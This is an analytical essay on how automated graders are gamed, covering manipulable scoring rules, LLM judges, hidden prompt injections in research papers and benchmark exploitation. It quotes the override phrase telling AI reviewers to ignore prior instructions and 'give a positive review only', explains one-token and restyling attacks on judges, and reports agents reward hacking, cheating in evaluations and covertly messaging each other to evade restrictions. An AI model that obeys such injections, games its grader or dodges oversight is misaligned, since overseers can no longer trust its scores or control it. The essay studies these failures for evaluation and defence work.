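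The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035, so the formula predicts that participants would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, so the predicted drop is about three. Both rules rewarded outgoing calls, which were much harder to manipulate.

Manipulation makes the formula less accurate because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Participants at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th, so the formula partly measured that ability instead of income. If everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the researchers could add a constant to the formula and lose no accuracy.

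The table shows the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics. This gap is averaged over all the characteristics in the experiment.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and revealing it limited the increase to 9.3%, which avoided more than half of the error added by disclosure. Payments were still most accurate when the formula was hidden.

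The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported increases of 17% and 6% from the same experiment. The effect also varied with what the app predicted. For income alone, revealing the standard rule raised the error only from $3.55 to $3.68, which is well within the margin of error. Björkegren and colleagues say in their appendix that they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, so the average probably overstates how easily people could manipulate a typical rule.

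The experiment also tested secrecy under unusually good conditions. Each challenge lasted a week, and the researchers never gave participants a hidden rule for a characteristic whose formula they had already seen. Nobody could spend months testing the rule with 30 SIM cards, or buy lessons from someone who had. On the other hand, the open rules were unusually easy to exploit, because they used at most three behaviours and came with a calculator. The 23% is best read as the loss from giving complete instructions to people who would otherwise know almost nothing. A real owner would usually be choosing between a published rule and one that coaches partly understand, so keeping the rule secret would preserve less accuracy.

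Retraining a secret rule as people adapt doesn't necessarily solve this. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule had done without retraining. Couto and colleagues similarly found that lenders who adapt faster can end up in a state where gaming by unqualified applicants prevails. Each new rule is based on what people did under the previous one, and they change their behaviour again once it is introduced.

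### Who benefits from a secret

Even when a scoring rule is secret, candidates who can pay a good coach or have well-informed friends usually learn more about it than other candidates, who have to guess.

An overall error rate can hide this unfairness. In the loan example, when the cutoff is 60 and 10% of applicants know about it, 20 people with inside knowledge get loans they can't repay. When the cutoff is 80 and 90% know about it, 20 people who would have repaid are turned down because nobody told them what to do. Both cases produce 20 errors, so they may look much the same to the lender.

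Publishing the rule removes the advantage of people who can buy information about it, but people with more money, time or skill can still act on it more easily. A good applicant who scores 65 can't reach a published cutoff of 80 without $750 to spare. In Kenya, people who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to manipulate their phone use than others did, even though the researchers had discussed ways of changing it with every participant.

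Other reasons to explain a scoring rule have nothing to do with exploits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) points out that European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data. An applicant who knows why a lender turned them down can also correct a mistake in their record.

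The strongest argument for publishing the rule is that it can direct people towards honest work, but this depends on what the rule rewards. Candidates who are told how to structure an essay can become better writers, whereas Edgenuity's published rule could teach pupils only to include keywords. If an owner is afraid to publish a rule because everyone would follow it, the rule may be bad, although even a good rule has to rely on proxies that people can fake.

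Owners can disclose some information about a grader and withhold the rest. For example, a testing company can publish what a good answer must do, with marked examples, while keeping its future questions and its list of known templates secret. Honest candidates need the criteria to prepare properly, and they don't need the list of templates.

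## What changes when the grader is a language model

An owner who uses a large language model as the grader may have no exact scoring rule to publish or keep secret. The owner describes good work in ordinary English, and the model turns that description into scores in a way nobody can fully explain. But anyone can usually rent the same model and test work on it.

### How the model arrives at a score

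A language model reads a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. To use one as a judge, the owner joins together some instructions, the question and the work, and asks for a verdict. The verdict is the likeliest continuation, or a random draw from the likely ones:

P(verdict | instructions + question + work)

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise grading, where the judge scores one answer, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. If a correct answer exists, the grader's owner can give the judge that answer and ask only whether the candidate's answer agrees with it.

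Edgenuity's software counted keywords, and nothing a pupil typed could change which words it counted. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the work being graded as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the instructions and only assess the work, but the training is imperfect, so if an essay includes a sentence demanding full marks, the model may follow it. Some job applicants try this technique, called prompt injection, in their CVs.

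Submitted work can also change the grade without containing instructions to the grader. Language models learn from text in which certain features often accompany praise, and they may respond to them even when the features are irrelevant to what is being graded. Yang, Hooi and colleagues found that all five language-model judges they tested tended to give higher scores to answers that were longer or used more italics. E-rater also overvalued length, but ETS knew the weight of every feature and could change it. The owner of a language-model judge has no list of feature weights and has to find such preferences by experiment.

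### One exploit, many graders

Many organisations build their judges on the same few models, so a trick that works on one of those models may work on homework at one organisation and job applications at another. This gives the person who finds it many more possible customers. The trick may even work on judges built on other models, which researchers call transfer.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple exploit that the researchers found by accident. They were training a model to solve problems, with a second model judging whether its answers matched the correct ones. The first model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a stock opening such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers then tried ten such empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on judges from several companies,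 using questions from five test sets. The table shows how often some of those judges accepted an empty answer. The last column is the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one test set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 12.4% | 57.7% |
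| o1 (OpenAI) | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The same ten answers affected all of these judges, but to very different degrees. Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics set and to none in a general set. Someone who had learned the trick from a Llama user would usually have found that it failed on o1. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best models, though the trick may well still transfer unevenly.

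Yang, Hooi and colleagues found much less transfer. Their program had 25 attempts to restyle an answer for a particular judge, changing things like its length and tone while trying to keep its meaning. This raised scores by roughly one to two points on a nine-point scale. When they gave the successful answers to a different judge, most of the success disappeared. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model gave higher scores to answers with special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores.

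Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, got a more worrying result with research papers. They used a model to rewrite each paper's framing until an AI reviewer scored it higher, then tested the new version on that reviewer and on others. Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points out of 10 when the same model had guided the rewriting and 0.88 when a different model reviewed the result, so about 60% of the gain carried over. But papers tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.20 points from that model and 1.93 from the older Sonnet 4, while papers tuned for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 from Sonnet 4.5. The choice of reviewer seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the paper had been tuned for that reviewer.

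The two results are easier to reconcile if transfer depends on the kind of change. Judges differ in which formatting they score highly, but probably all of them give higher scores to a paper that describes its contribution as important. If so, general exploits transfer best and are also the easiest to teach. Some exploits that are neither general nor easy to explain also transfer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that alterations computed on small open models, which anyone can download, also raised scores from larger commercial ones.

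### Hidden instructions in research papers

Perelman's team had to build a program to fool e-rater. When the grader is a language model, a writer can hide an instruction from human readers but not from the model by typing a sentence of plain English in white text. The writer doesn't need to know anything about how the model works.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* suggests the practice may have started with a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, about harsh conference reviews written by language models. Gelman, in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces it to the same post and a research paper from that December, and says both were meant to show that the exploit was possible, not to cheat.

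The public found out in July 2025, when the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 papers with lead authors from 14 institutions, according to Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Nature soon counted 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18, all on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Searches of four other preprint sites found none.

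The wording suggests that most of these authors copied their instructions. Seven of Lin's 18 papers contained exactly the same two sentences, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions and "give a positive review only". An eighth added a short address to AI reviewers before the same text. Two others combined instructions that appeared separately in five more papers. Lin takes the near-identical texts as a sign of social transmission, which is surely right for these papers. However, the sample exaggerates how common copying was, because Lin searched for known phrases and could easily have missed an author who had invented a new instruction.

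Eighteen is also a minimum, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Gelman noticed that some of those caught had replaced their preprints with clean versions, although the old ones were still online, and suggested that conferences search their stored submissions. Searching each year's submissions would show how fast the exploit spread, which can't be determined from the 18 preprints.

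### What the conferences did

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that hiding text to win a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use language models for their reviews. ICML reasoned that an author who offers a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept one. ICLR, another leading conference, treats an instruction that produces a positive AI review as collusion and holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a conference had rejected without review because it contained a hidden instruction. The rules hadn't explicitly forbidden such instructions, and the author had added this one without asking the co-authors.

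Some authors defended their instructions as traps for lazy reviewers. Lin replies that a genuine trap would ask for something that didn't benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper, whereas these instructions all asked for praise.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's 2026 conference caught reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers hid an instruction in every submission telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. Many of these reviewers had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result.

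The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues admit that it was easy to get around. It still caught hundreds of people in the field that builds language models. Either they hadn't heard about it or they didn't bother to act on what they'd heard, so information about a grader can be widely available without changing what people do.

NeurIPS, the third of the large machine-learning conferences, adopted a similar trap later in 2026, and it confused some honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to another file format. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then withdrew his objection when he found similar text in a second one. The organisers told reviewers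 who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask could still have blamed an innocent author.

### How much a hidden instruction raises the score

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had each of 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without the instruction from the seven preprints. They looked at papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, because higher scores have little room to rise.

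About 74% of those papers got a higher score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash when the instruction was present. The figure was 7% to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, depending on the conference, and 9% to 13% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these small effects may be ordinary variation, since a model doesn't always give the same paper the same score. For OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, the figure ranged from 26% for one conference to 96% for another.

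Gemini 3 Flash gave most papers at least an 8 even without the hidden instruction. A reviewer that generous isn't much use, and its high starting scores make the 74% less alarming than it sounds. Only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers scored below 8 without the instruction, and the instruction raised 62.6% of those to 8 or more, so it changed the result for about 8% of all the ICLR papers (0.133 × 0.626). For NeurIPS 2022, where more papers started below 8, it changed the result for about 29%.

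The wording and position of the instruction also made a large difference on Gemini 3 Flash, and the most effective wording almost completely controlled the outcome, so an author who copies the popular version isn't necessarily using an effective one.

### Practising at home

An operator can improve the wording of an inserted instruction by practising. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes a program that inserts an instruction into a paper, has a stand-in AI reviewer mark the paper, and revises the instruction based on the review. It repeats this until the paper gets full marks or the attempts run out. GRE candidates could already pay ETS to score practice essays, but they had to write each new version themselves. A language model can do both the marking and the rewriting, so the operator needs neither a coach nor much skill.

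Yang, Sha and colleagues used the same method without hiding anything. Their program could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction and discussion and rephrase its methods, but could not change the data, equations or results. It read three AI reviews, edited the paper to address them, got three new reviews and kept the edits only if the reviews had improved. It repeated this up to eight times. The average gain across three AI reviewers was 1.21 points out of 10, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point.

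Much of this came from repetition. On a smaller set of papers with Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite after one round of reviews added 0.33 points. Eight rounds with a fixed set of edits added 0.90, and the full method, which chose its edits in response to the criticism, added 1.53.

One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 with no new experiments. The AI reviewer had criticized it for using only two datasets. The rewritten paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated that phrase in its list of strengths, though it still criticized the narrow scope. Scores for papers with serious gaps in their experiments usually stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5, so they still depended partly on the science.

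It is harder to say how much of the gain was an exploit. A clearer introduction can help a reviewer see merit the paper already had, like the new title on the bicycle-repair guide. But three people compared 30 of the papers with their rewritten versions, without knowing which was which, and judged that only 20 had kept their scientific content. The conclusions and main claims had changed most. Some of the higher scores therefore probably came from claiming more than the evidence supported, which may mislead human reviewers too.

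### Repairs that take a day

Pearson took years to develop its first template detector, but the owner of a language-model judge can change its instructions in minutes. Zhao and colleagues tried leaving the question out of the prompt, so the judge saw only the candidate's answer and the correct one. On a set of school arithmetic problems, this cut the share of empty answers that Qwen2.5 72B accepted from 87.6% to zero. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes one weakness of this kind to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer, which may explain the drop. But on a set of more open questions, the same change only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see such questions to mark the answers.

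Quick repairs can also backfire. Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate of the large Qwen model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the small one from 12.6% to 40.4%. An owner who had tested the change on only one of the models would have been wrong about its effect on the other.

Retraining takes longer but worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 marked answers and added 20,000 that contained only an opening sentence and were labelled as wrong. A small judge trained on this mixture accepted empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, even though the ten used in the test weren't in its training data. It agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did. The retraining worked against one family of exploits, which someone had to identify first.

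Exploits based on style are harder to remove. One standard correction estimates how much of a score comes from features such as length and headings, and subtracts it. Yang, Hooi and colleagues found that this correction removed almost none of the gains from their restyled answers.

When many owners rent the same model, their graders share its weaknesses, but the model's maker can also fix them all with one update. This could stop an exploit from working everywhere within a day. However, the update can also change the scores of honest work, and an owner who doesn't keep regrading a fixed set of examples may not notice.

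### Selling a place in AI answers

A chatbot that searches the web acts as a grader when it selects which pages to cite and which brands to recommend. Companies that once paid only for search rankings now also pay for "generative engine optimisation", the work of getting a brand into chatbots' answers.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes one such product, a tracking service called Ranqo. Ranqo asks five AI engines a set of questions and records whether each answer mentions the customer's brand, how high the brand appears and in what tone. It also inspects the customer's web pages, and it repeats the measurements regularly. In one study, Ranqo asked each engine 50 questions about customer-management software ten times, producing 2,500 answers about ten brands. The paper comes from the seller's side and offers advice to smaller brands, but it is fairly candid. Customers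 can already buy such advice, though no one has shown that it works, and the paper proposes seven experiments to test whether particular recommendations cause any improvement.

*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search engines rely much more than Google's ordinary search on independent sites, rather than brands' own pages and social media. Chen advises companies to win coverage from such sites and to make their own pages easy for software to read. Companies can win coverage honestly by making a good product, but the finding also creates a market for paid mentions that look independent, which corrupt the grader's evidence as bought links do.

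Controlled experiments suggest that a page ranks higher when its brand is well known. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), researchers changed the brand and product names on a web page. The page ranked 0.44 positions higher with its real brand and product than with invented ones, and 0.19 positions higher with a less popular real brand than with an invented one. The original brand also gained 0.42 positions more than rewriting the page did. These differences are small, but they are bad news for a little-known firm that pays an optimiser to rewrite its website, because the optimiser can't supply a well-known name.

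Customers can easily mistake chance for success. Suppose an engine recommends a brand in 40% of its answers, and a consultant asks the same question ten times before and ten times after changing the brand's website. Even if the change does nothing, the second round has about a one in four chance of containing at least two more mentions than the first. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) guards against this mistake by comparing the effect of revealing a brand's name with the variation between identical prompts. Ranqo's data suggest that most brands' mentions are steadier than in this example, so a consultant could run a proper comparison fairly cheaply.

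The companies that run the engines can undermine the trade without announcing a policy. They can change the model, the sites it searches or the number of sources it cites, and consultants have to work out what changed from the answers. If chatbot makers sent altered answers to tracking services, as Google seems to do with software that tracks search rankings, customers would pay for measurements of answers that no shopper saw.

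### Paying for tricks that don't work

Some of the hidden instructions in the 2025 preprints may never have worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test on two rejected conference papers. The model still highlighted negatives when instructed not to. An instruction to write a positive review had no demonstrable effect either, because the model rated the papers very highly without it. Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

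Current models still follow some hidden instructions. When ICML tested its trap shortly before the deadline for 2026 submissions, most leading models included the two secret phrases more than 80% of the time. Those phrases were harmless, and some models seem to have become good at refusing only hidden requests for a better verdict. Li and colleagues' results show that other models hadn't learned to refuse those requests by the spring of 2026.

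An author can't know which model a reviewer will use, or whether the reviewer will use one at all. Suppose that 20% of reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot, half of them using a model that raises the score 75% of the time and half using one that raises it 10% of the time. The chance that the instruction improves any one review is:

0.2 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 8.5%

With three reviewers, the chance of improving at least one review is about 23%. If the conference scans submissions for hidden text, it may reject the paper before any reviewer opens it. These shares are invented, but a trick that works three times out of four in the laboratory may not be worth the risk in practice.

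People can still believe that a hidden instruction works. An author who hides one in a paper may credit it if the paper is accepted and blame a human reviewer if it isn't. Job applicants who hide text in their CVs can't tell whether it made a difference, and a brand whose mentions rise in the month after it hires a consultant can't tell whether the consultant's method was responsible. Some exploits therefore sell because buyers wrongly believe they work. This may be more common when the grader is a language model, because an instruction in plain English sounds as if it ought to work. Researchers who count every sale or hidden sentence as a successful exploit will overestimate how much scores have changed, because these are evidence only that somebody believed in the trick.

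## What follows for the evaluation and oversight of AI systems

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software usually marks, and on leaderboards, which rank models by their results. A benchmark marked by software is an automated grader, and the developers are its operators. Firms whose documents or products must pass an automated compliance check are in a similar position, as are contractors who produce training data for AI developers, if software scores their work.

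If these operators behave like exam candidates and app developers, one can argue as follows:

- The score departs from the target.
- Someone gains by raising the score.
- People can teach others how to raise it.
- The method spreads faster than the grader's owner can repair the grader.
- So the scores become less informative unless the owner keeps renewing the grader.

The conclusion also requires that some operators exploit the grader more than others. If they all gained ten points from the same exploit, the ranking would stay the same, and anyone who knew about the gain could subtract it.

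### High scores without the work

Many recent benchmarks test agents, models that can run programs, edit files and browse websites over many steps. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for weaknesses and build a working exploit. They tried it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws in total and got a nearly perfect score on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Some benchmarks left the correct answers within the agent's reach, and others let the agent alter the environment in which software later graded its work.

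BenchJack was looking for exploits, so its results show what an agent could do and not what agents usually do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore check whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. They measure the inflation on a task as:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

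Researchers examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, 67.0% of the runs showed evidence that shortcuts were available and that agents exploited them. G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These are serious distortions, but the 67.0% figure comes from only one benchmark, and G is known only where a score without the shortcut was available.

Some of the cases are also debatable. One task asked for an efficient way to sort a list, and the agent got full marks by submitting the best published solution. That score is misleading if the task was meant to test whether the agent could discover such a method, but reasonable if it only had to produce one, since a well-read engineer would have done the same.

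*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the exploitation of automated graders across several generations of models. Language-model judges examined 3,810 runs that had passed a task. They counted a run as a violation only if its record showed a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection between the exploit and the grade. The table gives the results for SWEBench Pro, a test of software repair. A task counts as exploited if any passing attempt on it was a violation.

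| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0% |

Most of the exploits used official solutions accidentally left where agents could find them. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the share never rose above 13%. Luo and colleagues say that differences in the test setups may have contributed to the fall in the newest models. A model that passed a task through an exploit might still have been able to solve it honestly.

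Scores on agent benchmarks can be very poor measures of what they are meant to capture, but how poor depends on the benchmark and the model. Fable 5 passed 49 tasks, but 36 of those passes were suspect, which a user couldn't have guessed from the total alone.

### What a developer gains

Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing. Good results raise a company's valuation, and the valuation doesn't fall when an academic questions them. This is one observer's opinion, but some developers do seem to have gone to a good deal of trouble to rank higher. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Terminal-Bench removed the agent and OpenBlock apologised. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded the benchmark's tests along with its agent. It said this was an accident,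 and Terminal-Bench invited it to resubmit.

Terminal-Bench distinguishes this kind of cheating from reward hacking, in which the model itself finds a loophole. Reward hacking can improve a developer's position on a leaderboard without the developer planning it or knowing about it.

The same developer loses when its model reward hacks during training. Developers buy large numbers of practice tasks, each with its own grader, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards a shortcut, the developer pays to teach the model the shortcut. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, found that buyers' most important quality requirement was a grader that models couldn't exploit. Unlike exam candidates and app sellers, leading developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce reward hacking.

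### Publishing the best of many attempts

The dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, shows how simple a teachable method can be. Visitors ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. People judge every answer, so Arena is not strictly an automated grader, but software turns their votes into the ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the result of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they learned about private testing from its organisers in November 2024.

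Suppose a company tests N versions of equal quality. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the expected score of the best one is:

true score + σ × c

Here σ is the typical size of the random error, and c depends on the number of versions: c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. This method takes one sentence to explain and requires no knowledge of how the ranking works.

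Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points and a typical gap of 12 points between identical copies. By the same calculation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

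LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the advantage of testing many versions is smaller, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new visitors vote. LMArena is right that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* assumed the spread between versions. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. The formula also supports LMArena's estimate, because a σ of 5 would give 11 points for 50 versions, and more votes make σ smaller.

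The organisers add that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. If the versions differ in quality, the highest score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the versions' true scores typically vary by 15 points and the random error is 10. The best of 27 would then score about 36 points above the average version. About 25 of those points would reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and 11 would be luck that later votes remove.

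A company and its customers can't learn from new votes whether voters' preferences match the model's usefulness. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena. More Arena data raised the share of comparisons the model won from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result isn't evidence about real Arena votes. This objection fairly limits the claim, but Koretz treats a large gain on one test and almost none on others as a sign of score inflation in schools.

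The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and let any developer submit models, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the old one was unclear on this point. If so, the old policy could have mainly benefited the companies that knew about the option, even if it was open to everyone.

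### Do methods pass between teams?

There is much less evidence that one developer learns exploits from another. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI used the same kind of shortcut on SWEBench Pro, which was to look for an existing solution. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers on a related benchmark that way. But this shortcut is an obvious thing to try, so the models could easily have arrived at it separately.

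Training material is a more likely channel. Barber and Denain found that vendors sell practice tasks to several AI developers at once, and that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A vendor whose tasks resemble a popular benchmark could give much of the industry the same preparation, as a coaching school does when it sells every pupil the same practice questions. According to *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, training on artificial questions that resemble a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. The study produced this effect under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show how often developers train on such questions.

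Public research can spread methods too. Since *The Leaderboard Illusion* was published, any developer has been able to read how to choose the best of many private results. More developers may well have tried it since then, but the paper's data end in April 2025, too early to show whether they have.

The claim that exploits spread from team to team therefore remains plausible but mostly unproven for leading AI developers. The claim that they spread faster than repairs are made is also less secure than it was for language tests, because a benchmark's owner can sometimes correct old scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers now require a full record of every passing run, and they reduced some of the agent ForgeCode's results to zero after finding that it had fetched solutions from the internet. Pearson, by contrast, could not realistically cancel the visas of everyone whose template it discovered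 two years later. But rescoring a benchmark can't undo an investment or a product launch that relied on the old result.

### A handful of developers

A market for exploits may need thousands of customers, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a trade in paid lessons is unlikely. The small number of companies also means that a benchmark's owner can examine every important submission, which Google can't do with every web page.

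But an exploit can spread faster when there are few operators. If five companies dominate a field, the share using an exploit rises by 20 percentage points in a day when one of them adopts it. Knowledge also spreads between companies when engineers change employers and researchers publish papers. Many leaderboards also have more competitors than the objection implies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covered 42 providers and 243 models.

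The objection hardly applies to compliance checks and contract labelling, where the operators could number in the thousands. If a regulator's software checks that a company's safety document covers every required topic, a consultant can write one document with blanks for the company's name and product and sell it to hundreds of clients. If software scores contractors by how often they agree with each other, they can all ask the same language model and agree almost perfectly, even when it is wrong. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs". Nobody in these examples needs to understand safety or the labelled work any better to get a good score, so the argument from exploit markets probably applies better to them than to the leading developers.

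Legal penalties could change the calculation. With g for the gain from passing, L for the penalty and d for the chance of detection, an exploit is worth using when:

g > dL

If a pass is worth $1 million, a $5 million fine doesn't deter a company that expects a 10% chance of detection, because the expected loss is $500,000. At a 25% chance, the expected loss rises to $1.25 million and the fine does deter. Losing a place on a leaderboard is usually a much smaller penalty, and sometimes the company can resubmit. Penalties work best against clear deception. A false statement to a regulator may be a crime, but writing a vague paragraph on each required topic probably isn't. The gain from passing can also be very large where failing the check would keep a product off the market.

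### Exploits without human teachers

A stronger objection is that AI systems can find exploits themselves, so it may not matter much whether people teach them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to break the rules in its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked made such attempts without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, made such attempts in 14.1% of runs. More capable models didn't consistently try to cheat more often.

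In the Bass equation, this means p, the rate of independent discovery, can be high. In the earlier example, where most pupils copied the trick, it took almost eight months to reach half of them. If p were 0.5 per month and nobody copied anyone, it would take about six weeks. A developer that accidentally rewards a shortcut in training also gives every copy of the model the same habit at once, whereas a pupil has to tell the others one by one.

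AI agents can also teach each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found unauthorised ways around the company's restrictions in training and testing, and passed them to other agents through messages that OpenAI hadn't meant to allow. In July this led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had rebuilt the message system on 8 July, but by the end of that day the agents had found a new way to exchange messages. They adapted much faster than PTE coaches, who needed weeks or months.

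Some of that effort was useless, as it was for many buyers of human exploits. Many of the agents already had the answers to their test tasks but kept looking for more, because they had read in a published description of the test that the grader would check how a solver had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check.

Human teaching matters less where agents can explore the grader during a test, but the case for renewing tests is stronger there, since exploits can appear even if no developer wants them. Developers can also respond to exploits by retraining the model, which a testing company can't do with its candidates. The fall from 73% to 11% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may have come partly from training, but Luo and colleagues don't claim that it did, because the older and newer runs may have had different access to the solutions.

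### When a test wears out without an exploit

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026. The benchmark consists of short games with no instructions, and a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched it in March, the best model scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup.

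Evidence beyond these scores points to real progress at the task, which someone who exploits a grader usually has no reason to make. A graph of the scores alone would look much like the spread of a leaked answer list, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the 62.7% came from games outside the public set. Astra's notes recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, as a player who understood the game might. In a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

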